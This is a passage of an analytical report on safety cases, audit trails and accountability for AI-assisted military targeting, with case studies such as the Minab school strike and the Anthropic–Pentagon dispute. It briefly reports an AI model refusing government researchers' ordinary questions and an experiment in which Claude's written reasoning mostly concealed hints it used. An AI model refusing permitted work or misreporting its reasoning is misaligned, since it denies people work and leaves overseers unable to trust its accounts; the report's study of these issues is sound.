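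People who write a safety case usually want the system to be approved, so they tend to notice evidence that supports it. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that engineers have long had a remedy, which is to write down "defeaters", the objections that would make a claim fail. The third column of the table lists some, and a reviewer should be able to add others and insist on an answer before the system enters service.

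### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan without being hit by the enemy, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the official review, explained in a speech that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes.

The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the aircraft's safety case, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave criticised all three and called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that had missed the key dangers (quoted on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's page *The Nimrod Review*). BAE had presented the work as complete although about 40% of the hazards were still open and about 30% unclassified.

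Many of the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a matter of filling in forms to confirm this. A targeting programme could easily make the same mistake with software that has already supported thousands of strikes. The software's record may be even less informative than the Nimrod's, because an army may never learn that a building it destroyed was full of families, whereas the loss of an aircraft is obvious.

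Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists the review's six principles for a better document: it should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". Those principles are hard to reconcile with a method that yields 34 items of evidence for one component. A programme could archive the evidence and keep the argument to a few pages, which the approvers should be able to read. They would be most likely to notice if a claim about ten-minute reviews didn't match their shifts.

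### Who accepts the remaining risk

No safety case removes all risk, so a named official has to accept the residual risk. Under US acquisition rules, a programme manager can accept Medium and Low risks, a programme executive officer accepts Serious ones, and the armed service's top acquisition official accepts High ones. The invented system's risk would be High even if it met its threshold, because one mistaken strike a day is still frequent and each can kill people.

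All three officials work in the organisation that buys the system. The most senior one has other programmes to consider and may care less about this one's schedule, but is still responsible for buying equipment. The user representative, who must also agree to Serious and High risks, has good reason to want a system that finds launchers before they fire.

Britain changed its military aviation rules after the Nimrod review. Named officers, called duty holders, are personally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft their people fly. A station commander who can't make a risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable must refer it to a more senior officer, in a chain that ends with the head of the service. Since 2010 the Military Aviation Authority has set the rules and checked that officers follow them. It is part of the Ministry of Defence but separate from the air force and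 the team that buys the aircraft.

This arrangement would probably not cover a computer at headquarters that nominates buildings as targets, because the authority regulates flying. The ministry itself would have to decide whether to accept the contractor's safety case.

Civil industries separate the decision further from the people who want the system. The US Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics said it could not do both properly, and in 1974 Congress split it up and gave the regulation of civil reactors to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A builder who delays a reactor loses money immediately, while an inspector who refuses a licence does not, even though the accident that the delay might prevent may never happen.

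Aviation shows how such a separation can weaken. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, including work on the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people.

### Who could be independent of the army

When the military buys, tests, uses and classifies a targeting system, almost everyone who knows enough to judge it works for the military or one of its suppliers. An independent reviewer would need a security clearance, access to records of failures as well as successes, enough technical knowledge to question the tests, and the power to delay the system. The reviewer's budget and career also shouldn't depend on the programme's success. Giving a reviewer the title of independent adviser isn't enough, as QinetiQ's role on the Nimrod showed.

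The Pentagon's operational test office is the closest existing body to an independent reviewer with the power to block a system, because it answers partly to Congress, but it can't forbid a system's use. The Pentagon is also setting up a team to assess and oversee AI models under the 2026 defence authorisation act. IAPS reports that the team will develop a standard assessment framework. That could make tests more consistent, but the team works within the department that wants to use the models.

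Judges are independent but reluctant to intervene in wartime. In April 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to block a Pentagon decision about an AI supplier while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's concern about judges managing how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict". Courts can also rule only on disputes brought by someone with legal standing, which a family in an enemy city rarely has.

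Some independent review is possible even when a system is secret. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose experts have clearances and inspect the plants where the Energy Department builds and maintains nuclear weapons. The board can only make recommendations, but the energy secretary has to answer them publicly. A similar board for targeting could read classified test results and publish whether a system met its limit without revealing how the system worked. The board would be stronger if the army had to answer its recommendations before using the system.

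### What AI companies mean by a safety case

AI companies also use the terms "safety case" and "red-teaming", but often not as safety engineers do. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse them of "safety revisionism", or keeping the old terms while removing much of what made them useful. Their main example is Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in which the company describes using a safety case to set a target for how robust its protections should be.

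Khlaaf and Myers West object that this reverses the order of the work. Society, or a body acting for it, sets the limit on risk before the engineer uses a safety case to show that a system meets it. If a company derives the limit from its own safety case, the people who measure the risk also decide how much of it others must bear. For the invented system, the developer could measure ten mistaken strikes a day and then propose ten as the limit.

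Khlaaf and Myers West also object to the claims themselves, such as one company's claim that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe". They complain that such claims come with no number, no particular use and no definition of a catastrophe. An engineer could not test this claim the way a tester can count schools on a target list.

Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar complaint about red-teaming. In cybersecurity, the term means staging an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it, not just trying to get harmful output from a model. They fear that the officials responsible for accepting risk will hear familiar terms and assume that a model has met a military standard.

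No company appears to have answered this charge publicly, but there is a reasonable defence. A company that sells a general model doesn't know all the ways customers will use it, so it can't write a safety case for each one. Its frameworks mostly concern its own decisions about training and release, and dangers such as helping someone make a biological weapon, for which no accident record or agreed limit exists. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that applying systematic safety methods to tests of a model's capabilities can be constructive. Cybersecurity had also changed the meaning of "red team", a term it took from military war games, before AI companies adopted it.

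The companies' use of the term "safety case" does little harm while their documents guide only their own decisions. It becomes dangerous if a programme manager puts a supplier's "safety case" about biological weapons in the file for a targeting system and treats that system's safety as settled. The manager can avoid this by asking which system, use, place and limits the document covers. A supplier's framework will rarely cover nominating buildings as targets in a particular city.

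### What Anthropic and the Pentagon could not see

A safety case for a targeting system that contains a commercial language model needs information from both the supplier and the military. The supplier knows how it trained the model and what weaknesses its own tests found. The military knows what users ask, what data they supply and what happened after a strike. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that company secrecy and military classification together make independent scrutiny even harder. In 2026, a court case between Anthropic and the Pentagon made some of the details public.

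The military version of Claude includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company can't directly see how the Pentagon uses the model and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. Anthropic might therefore never have learned of it if Claude had left signs of civilian life out of a hundred summaries in Iran.

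The Pentagon can't fully see how the model works either. Its lawyers conceded that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. The concession helped Anthropic in court, but it also means the Pentagon would have the same difficulty understanding a replacement.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that, judging by Claude's training and tests, it was not safe for either use. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told the company that its concerns were understandable but other suppliers had never raised them. Three days later, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the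 Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and the courts have ruled differently on each. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, ruling that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law does not require the supplier to be hostile. The majority thought Claude's training alone could constrain military operations, even if Anthropic had no access to the model afterwards.

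The appeals court also accepted that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The evidence included a case in which Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency. Lin's order identifies the agency as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the problem.

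Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk and that the department was not using Claude for "war activities" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

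A safety engineer would take the fear of refusals seriously. If the invented system's language model refused to summarise a file on a real launcher, the launcher might stay off the list and fire at troops. But a tester can measure how often the model refuses, and the army can have analysts ready to summarise those files instead. A refusal is also easier to notice than a fluent summary that leaves out the school.

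The Pentagon's supporters have a good argument about who should decide how the armed forces fight, since an elected government has a better claim to do so than a company. Thayer (2026) writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the August decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Yet a supplier's warning that its product is unreliable for some task is useful evidence whoever makes the decision. An airline that received such a warning from an engine maker would put it in the aircraft's operating limits. The Pentagon could refuse Anthropic a veto and still record the warning in a safety case.

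Anthropic's two bans would not have prevented the hypothetical system's errors, because a person approves each of its strikes. Shoker and Dorsey criticise such company "red lines" for drawing attention to fully autonomous weapons and away from the decision-support systems the same companies are already helping to build.

Changing suppliers also sets back safety testing. In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If a targeting system got a new language model, even a better one, testers would have to start again on its summaries. IAPS proposes procurement standards that would help a little, including a requirement that suppliers disclose how far their models' reasoning can be interpreted.

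### The case for fielding early

Delaying a system can also kill people, because an army without it still chooses targets. That army may miss launchers that kill its own troops, or strike schools that the system would have recognised. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes a day on its analysts' advice, and three of them are mistaken. If a new system could reduce this to one a day without changing the number of strikes, a six-month delay would allow about 360 mistaken strikes that the system could have prevented.

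The result reverses if the army uses the system to strike more buildings. At 1,000 strikes a day with an error rate of 1%, ten would be mistaken, seven more than before. Fielding the system immediately would then add about 1,260 mistaken strikes in the same six months. All these figures are invented, but they show that the case for fielding the system quickly depends on how the army will use it. The case would be much stronger if the commander promised to keep the number of strikes unchanged.

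In the Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Hegseth made the general argument for speed, writing that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment. He wanted the newest commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of public release. He also ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a clause allowing "any lawful use". The heading of the relevant passage, which Lin's order quotes, dismisses earlier thinking on responsible AI as "Utopian Idealism".

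The concern about rivals is fair. A country that takes three years to approve each model will fight with old software, and an old model may make more mistakes than a new one. But a 30-day target leaves little time for a safety case. To investigate 3,000 buildings in a month at half a day each, the hypothetical army would need about 70 full-time investigators, and a newer model might arrive just as they finished. The contract clause is a separate problem, because a safety case covers a stated use and "any lawful use" includes uses that nobody has tested. Under such contracts, the military would have to set narrower limits for itself, which it can still do.

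Supporters of early fielding also argue that AI protects civilians. The Pentagon claims that an AI assistant cut the time for validating civilian information by 97%, which would shorten a one-hour check of a building to less than two minutes. According to Shoker and Dorsey, this claim comes from an annual report to Congress on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The center also built a "civilian environment layer" for Maven.

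Staff could use the saved time to check more sources for the same building, which might well save lives, or they could validate 33 buildings in the time they once spent on one. Shoker and Dorsey ask why the Pentagon was not already using such tools if they protect civilians. An army has less excuse for skipping a check for civilians that takes two minutes, and Shoker and Dorsey add that technology which makes extra precautions feasible can raise the legal standard an army has to meet.

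### Conditions for a limited start

An army can field a system with restrictions on its use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends five measures for commanders who use AI decision-support systems. Commanders should set the time, place and circumstances in which people may use the system. Operators should train on its limits, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an exam. Units should renew their certification regularly, and each should have an officer responsible for AI who documents errors and harm.

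These measures would help the hypothetical army support the last claim in its safety case. A commander could authorise the software for one district outside the crowded centre, and withdraw permission when the front moves or refugees arrive. Regular certification would give testers a fixed date for repeating the seeded-error tests. An exam could show that approvers know what "no known civilian presence" means, but not that they will catch mistakes when they are busy.

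CSET's five measures apply mainly to the forces that use the system. They set no maximum rate of mistaken strikes, and they give nobody outside those forces the power to refuse permission to field it. A unit could have trained operators, a current certificate and a responsible officer and still carry out ten mistaken strikes a day.

On the present evidence, an official applying the threshold would refuse to let the invented system support 1,000 strikes a day. The official could let analysts use its nominations as leads, but forbid any strike until someone had confirmed the building's use with evidence that did not come from the software. Investigators would then learn what some of the buildings were, and could test the claim about the model against those cases. The permission could expire after three months unless an independent reviewer agreed to renew it, which would give a commander who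 wanted to keep the system a reason to fund the tests.

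## Keeping records and investigating mistaken strikes

An audit trail is a set of records from which an outsider can reconstruct what the system recommended, on what data, and what people did with the recommendation. A reviewer deciding after three months whether to renew the invented system's permission needs these records for its nominations, and an investigator working out why an aircraft bombed a school needs them for a single nomination. If the army doesn't collect the records at the time, nobody can recreate most of them later.

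### What to record for each nomination

Suppose the invented system labels a school as a barracks and nominates it as a target, an approver accepts the nomination, and an aircraft destroys the building. The table lists the records an investigator would need, with an invented example of what each might show.

| Record | What it might reveal |
|---|---|
| The version and settings of every model, and the standing instructions to the language model | A supplier had replaced the language model two days after the last test |
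| Every input, with its date and origin | The database entry was six years old, and two of the three supporting reports had copied it |
| The output of each component, with its confidence | The image detector was 60% confident, but the summary said "active barracks" |
| What the approver's screen showed, what the approver opened, and for how long | The approver read the summary for 20 seconds and never opened the newest photograph |
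| Every change that people made, with the time and their reasons | An analyst deleted the words "possibly disused" |
| The result of the strike, and any later correction | Damage analysts wrote "barracks destroyed", and an aid group reported a school two days later |

The recorded viewing time is only an upper limit on how long an approver studied a file, because the approver can open it, answer the telephone for ten minutes and come back. If commanders use these times to rank their staff, some approvers will leave files open to look more thorough.

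The army should also keep the nominations that approvers rejected, because they contain the errors that people caught. Storage is not much of an obstacle. At 100 megabytes per record, 1,000 nominations a day produce three terabytes a month, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

The records have to last for years, because reports of civilian deaths can arrive long after a strike. The Pentagon's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) mentions that US Africa Command was working on procedures for investigating events more than five years old.

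### What a log cannot explain

The log of the school strike would include the detector's 60% confidence score for the building being a barracks, but not the reason for that score. An engineer could save every number the network computed to produce it and still not learn whether it depended on the shape of the roof, the wall around the yard or a shadow.

A language model can give reasons for a conclusion, but they may not be the ones that produced it. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. An investigator should therefore check a model's explanation of a nomination just like any other output.

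Investigators could rerun the system without the old database entry, keeping everything else the same, to see whether it still nominated the school. If the system's confidence fell from 95% to 20%, the entry was probably decisive. Language models often give different answers to the same input, so investigators would have to repeat the run, perhaps 100 times, and count how many summaries left out the evidence of a school.

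Rerunning the system can help explain a mistaken strike only if investigators use the same software and data. Suppose the army corrects the school's database entry the day after the strike and doesn't keep the old one. The system will then correctly reject the school as a target, and the rerun won't show why it made the original mistake. Investigators also can't repeat the original run if the supplier has retired the model and nobody saved a copy.

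An update, even a good one, also voids earlier test results, and the approvers' measured catch rate may no longer hold if developers redesign the screen approvers use. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), an account of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Palantir changed Maven after the strike on the school in Minab. According to an unnamed source, the software now looks for facts that would disqualify a target and for inconsistencies that people missed, and it has already found some. Investigators would need the version from 28 February to reconstruct what users saw that day.

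### How civil aviation investigates accidents

Airliners carry one recorder for flight data, such as speed and control positions, and another for cockpit sound. Both record every flight, so the evidence exists before anyone knows it will matter. US operators must also notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, even if nobody was hurt. Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which neither writes nor enforces the flying rules. In targeting, an approver who nearly accepted a strike on a clinic could make a similar report, and the army would learn about the weakness without anyone dying.

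The safety board is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration, so it can criticise how the regulator certified an aircraft. It can't issue rules, but the transportation department has to answer its recommendations within 90 days. Under the international rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the only purpose of such an investigation is to prevent further accidents. Investigators do not assign blame, and US law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors and courts can still act, but must do so separately. The reasoning is that a pilot who fears prison will say less, and that investigators should look beyond "pilot error" if the next pilot would make the same error.

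An army could copy the recorders and the confidential reports fairly easily, but the independent investigator would be much harder to copy. Under Annex 13, the country where the accident happened leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated and built the aircraft take part. If the same rule applied to a US strike on Iranian territory, Iran would lead the inquiry and American investigators would assist, which neither government would accept during a war.

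Even aviation's system of accident investigation works badly when a government's own forces cause the disaster. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran led the investigation, as the rules provide, and blamed a misaligned radar and an operator who mistook the airliner for a threat. Canada's Transportation Safety Board objected that the report described what happened without explaining why. The decisive records belonged to the missile unit, because the aircraft's recorders could show only what its crew did.

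### Whether military accident rules cover a mistaken strike

It is unclear whether a planned strike on the wrong building counts as a mishap, and this also affects how the military investigates the strike. After a serious crash, the U.S. Air Force usually runs a legal investigation and a separate safety investigation, in which witnesses can speak under a promise that the military won't use their statements to discipline them.

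The Pentagon opened a command investigation into the Minab strike. According to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, Central Command appointed a general from outside the command to lead it. The general has some distance from the people who planned the strike, but was still appointed by the command that carried it out. Command investigations can also lead to discipline, which gives witnesses a reason to be careful about what they say.

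In a separate process, assessors decide whether it is "more likely than not" that a US operation harmed civilians. The monitoring group Airwars has reviewed hundreds of these assessments and found that they haven't examined the technology used in choosing the target (*The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026). The software's role in a mistaken strike can therefore go uninvestigated, because the assessors don't examine it and accident investigators, who know how to examine equipment, may have no authority to investigate the strike.

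Mistaken strikes are harder to investigate individually in a large war. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, studied the problem for the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. According to the Department of War's summary of the study, intense fighting may require estimates for a whole area instead of an assessment of each incident. Such an estimate might show roughly how many civilians died, but not that one of the strikes began with an old database entry.

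### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan killed three people. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car, and the blast killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few metres away. Rescuers searched around the car and found human remains, which his brother Anmar identified.

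Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify the night's targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said. In January 2025 the military sent the family a letter of condolence that did not describe the circumstances of the strike. In a review that summer, the Pentagon acknowledged that the raids had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi.

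Airwars and The Independent asked the military whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson replied that a "comprehensive internal investigation" had found no indication that anyone used AI at any point in choosing the target. The spokesperson added that the military had "no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described.

The two answers are compatible only if the investigators had no records that could have shown AI's role. In that case, finding "no indication" of AI is very weak evidence that it wasn't used. Airwars says only that this "appeared" to be the first time the US military had accepted killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike. Moore spoke about the night's targets as a group, so her remark doesn't prove that software found this one. It is also unclear whether the strike was mistaken. The car may have been a lawful target and al-Rawi a bystander,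 in which case any failure was in the estimate of who was nearby.

One line in each target's file listing the software that contributed to the nomination would have answered the question about AI. This is not technically difficult. Airwars reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven's computer vision, created a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. Its director mentioned the notice in 2025, and it may not have existed at the time of the strike. The notice would help an investigator only if it stayed attached when someone copied the product into a target file.

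### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

The early death tolls came mostly from Iranian officials. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva said 150 students had died, a figure Stewart and Ali, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, could not confirm. According to the Tehran Times' *UN special rapporteur describes Minab school attack as war crime*, UN experts then put the toll at a minimum of 165 schoolgirls, and later UN statements put it at a minimum of 168 people. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* gave at least 175 in March. Fox News put the Iranian claims at between 168 and 180 and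 quoted a journalist who doubted them, partly because some residents spoke of 65 dead boys at what was supposed to be a girls' school.

A later count is lower and much more detailed. According to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran*, the prosecutor in Minab announced on 9 April that 156 people had died, 120 of them pupils, and the UN's fact-finding mission cited this figure in September. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) lists 73 boys and 47 girls among the pupils, along with 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. These add up to 156 and show that the school also taught boys. Bloomberg's investigation gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The extra three children may not have been pupils, but neither account explains the difference. The figure of 156 is the best available, though it comes from a government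 at war with the United States.

The outdated record is the best-documented cause. The school's grounds belonged to the naval base next door until 2015, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still listed the site as military. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*, a commentary, says nobody had updated the entry since at least 2013. Satellite images show that walls and new entrances separated the school from the base by 2017. A 2018 image shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls, and a December 2025 image published by Amnesty International (2026) shows people in front of the building. The school also had a website and appeared by name on online maps.

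The Los Angeles Times reports that at least one US analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, in a system that had no connection to the main targeting database. Even a complete log of Maven would not contain this note, because the software never received it. The log would show an old entry and no warning. Investigators would have to search other systems for information that should have reached the target file.

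Most of what is known about AI's role comes from unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's investigation. They told Bloomberg that the site went into Maven with its old classification and came out among the targets recommended for the first day. Maven cut work on the target lists from hours to minutes. Some of Central Command's staff relied too heavily on the software and expected it to flag stale information, although it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

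The officials and the company may both be right, because software can do everything its contract requires while its users believe it does more. An investigator with a copy of the screen could check whether anything on it, such as a green tick beside the site, suggested that the software had verified the entry. No copy of the screen is public, nor is any record of how the software ranked the school.

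*Kill Chain* argues that the press wasted its attention on Claude, because computer vision and data fusion do the targeting work and language models only help users search and summarise. Its emphasis on the database fits what officials said later. But the writer admits relying on public demonstrations and training material, which can't rule out that a language model summarised the file on the school.

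The commentary also describes a very similar mistake from before Maven, NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three journalists. The CIA had been trying to locate a Yugoslav supply agency but used outdated maps. The State Department knew that the embassy had moved, but the military's database did not include the new address. Jon Lindsay, who served as a Navy intelligence officer in that war, found that each review of the target had relied on the one before it. An analyst telephoned headquarters with doubts on the night of the strike but couldn't say exactly what was wrong.

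Investigators provisionally concluded in March that US forces were responsible for the Minab strike. In July CNN reported that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By September, officials said, the main report had been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth wanted to hold it back until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing.

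On 27 November, more than three weeks after the elections, the report was still secret. The United States had not formally accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had linked the damage to an American attack when he spoke to the House of Representatives in May. A UN mission had published its findings by then. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, though this conclusion is not binding.

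In aviation, a final report after nine months would not be late, because complex investigations often take more than a year. But investigators usually publish the basic facts within about a month, and they can warn other operators at once if they find a dangerous fault. For Minab, an early notice could have confirmed that a US missile hit the school and prompted other commands to recheck old entries. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to send its report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing the investigation. But the Pentagon decides when the investigation is complete, so it could still delay the report.

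### The US civilian-harm programme

The Pentagon had built an organisation to investigate such strikes and learn from them. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, it drew up a plan with 133 actions, which included placing specialist staff in each command and creating a shared database of civilian harm. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, reported that by February 2025 the department had mostly met seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly met the other four. The database was due to open in October 2025.

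None of the objectives was complete by the deadline at the end of September 2025. Some of the delay came before any cuts. Fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee didn't decide which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024. Then, in February 2025, two senior officials proposed major changes to the programme. By April 2026 Hegseth had not announced a decision on them, but the department had already stopped paying for the database, the committee had stopped meeting, and many of the specialists had left or moved to other work.

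The inspector general warned that the department may no longer comply with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. The Pentagon's policy chief rejected a recommendation to draw up a compliance plan. A former head of harm assessments at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence told The Intercept (2026) that the review was a "whitewash" that played down the damage. Representative Adam Smith told an Army leader, "You are in violation of the law right now", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*.

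The center's staff fell from about 40 to nine, a cut of more than three-quarters, though its own annual report describes it as about two-thirds. A critic quoted by The Intercept (2026) says that those who remain have no view of current operations. The lost database was meant to help corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. On the day the inspector general's review came out, the commander of the Iran war said that the United States had no means of corroborating such reports.

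It is uncertain whether a full civilian-harm team would have prevented the Minab strike. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site. These reviews had been routine in recent years but were not compulsory. An analyst who looked for schools beside the naval base would have had a good chance of finding the one there, which had its own website. But each member of a ten-person team would have had to check about 100 targets to cover the first day's list, and commanders had also excluded the team from the planning.

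Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that US forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts to the programme, and that the reaction may lead to its partial restoration. Central Command held a meeting of experts on civilian harm in October.

### Secrecy and outside inspection

An army has good reasons to keep much of an audit trail secret. The file on a warehouse may rest on a report from a neighbour, whom the enemy would kill if it identified them. A photograph can reveal how much detail a satellite captures, and its date can reveal when the satellite passes over. An enemy that learned that the software rejects any site with a painted football pitch might also paint one beside its launchers, which would endanger real schools as well as the army's troops.

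These security reasons don't cover everything an army might withhold, and they don't include embarrassment or an election. Without naming a source or describing a sensor, an army could say whether AI contributed to a strike, how old the main record was and whether a person had opened the original images. In the Minab case, the location, the type of missile and many of the satellite images are already public. The reason a 2019 note failed to reach the targeting database may be more sensitive, but inspectors with security clearances could examine it in private.

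In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, leads inspectors who examine how the intelligence agencies use surveillance, and publishes an annual report that covers serious errors. A similar office for targeting could choose target nominations at random, read the complete files and publish how many it found to be wrong. The inspectors would need to choose the files themselves, because an army that picked them could leave out mistaken strikes, such as one on a school. Inspectors might also become too sympathetic to the people they visit. Fixed terms and outside experts could reduce that risk but not remove it.

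A Dutch case shows why someone other than the military that carried out a strike should hold a copy of the records. In June 2015 Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the secondary explosion killed at least 70 civilians. An independent commission investigated the attack but could not see the aircraft's video because the defence ministry believed it no longer existed. The ministry found the video a few weeks after the commission published its report in January 2025.

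An army can also make changes to its logs detectable without disclosing the logs. A computer can reduce a file to a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one word in the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. At the end of each day, the invented army could calculate a hash for each of its 1,000 nominations and give the list to a court or an inspector general. If someone later changed the record of the school strike, its hash would no longer match the one on the list. An inspector could check that record without seeing the other 999.

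Each file needs to contain a long random number, because otherwise an enemy who obtained the hashes could guess the contents of a short record and check the guess against its hash. The records also need consecutive numbers, so that a missing one leaves a gap. A seal shows only that nobody has changed a record since the day it was sealed. If the damage analyst labelled the ruins of a school "barracks destroyed", the hash will preserve the mistake, and somebody will still have to find out what the building was.

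## Assigning responsibility for mistaken strikes

Suppose investigators reconstruct the invented system's strike on the school and find that the database entry was six years old, the approver read the summary for 20 seconds, and eight people died. Responsibility might fall on the approver, the commander, the official who accepted the residual risk, the company that built the software, or the state.

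An accountability gap exists when no person or body has to answer for a harm, legally or in practice. This can happen because nobody was at fault, because somebody was at fault but nobody can prove it, or because the fault is on record but has no consequences. Better records help when proof is missing, but not when no court will hear a family's case.

### The approver

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. Unless the treaty says otherwise, the accused must have acted with intent and knowledge. An approver who mistakes a school for a barracks doesn't know the fact that would make the strike a crime. The mistake doesn't have to be reasonable, so even a very careless approver would probably be innocent under this test.

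Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, can be enough for criminal liability. Additional Protocol I condemns attacks on civilians carried out "wilfully". The Red Cross's commentary reads that word as including recklessness but not ordinary negligence, and the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same view in 2003 when it convicted a Bosnian Serb general over the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo. ICC judges have read their own treaty more narrowly, and in 2014 the court's appeals chamber required virtual certainty that the harmful consequence would follow.

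Extending liability to recklessness still wouldn't cover every careless approver, because a reckless person has to be aware of the risk. An approver who approved a strike despite a warning that nobody had confirmed the building's use for six years might be reckless. If the screen showed only "active barracks", the approver may have had no particular risk in mind. A display that hides uncertainty therefore makes mistakes more likely and makes it harder to convict the person who approves them.

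National military law can go further. US service members can face a court-martial for dereliction of duty through simple negligence, without proof of a war crime. Prosecutors must still show what duty the approver neglected, which is hard if the approver spent the full 20 seconds that the army allowed for each review.

### The commander

Under the Rome Statute, commanders are criminally responsible for their forces' crimes if they knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that those forces were committing or about to commit them, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The test under Additional Protocol I is whether commanders had information that should have enabled them to reach that conclusion. The difference matters when an army does not count its mistaken strikes, because a commander who receives only a daily total of targets hit may have no information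 that would serve as a warning, although a court could say that the commander should have asked for it.

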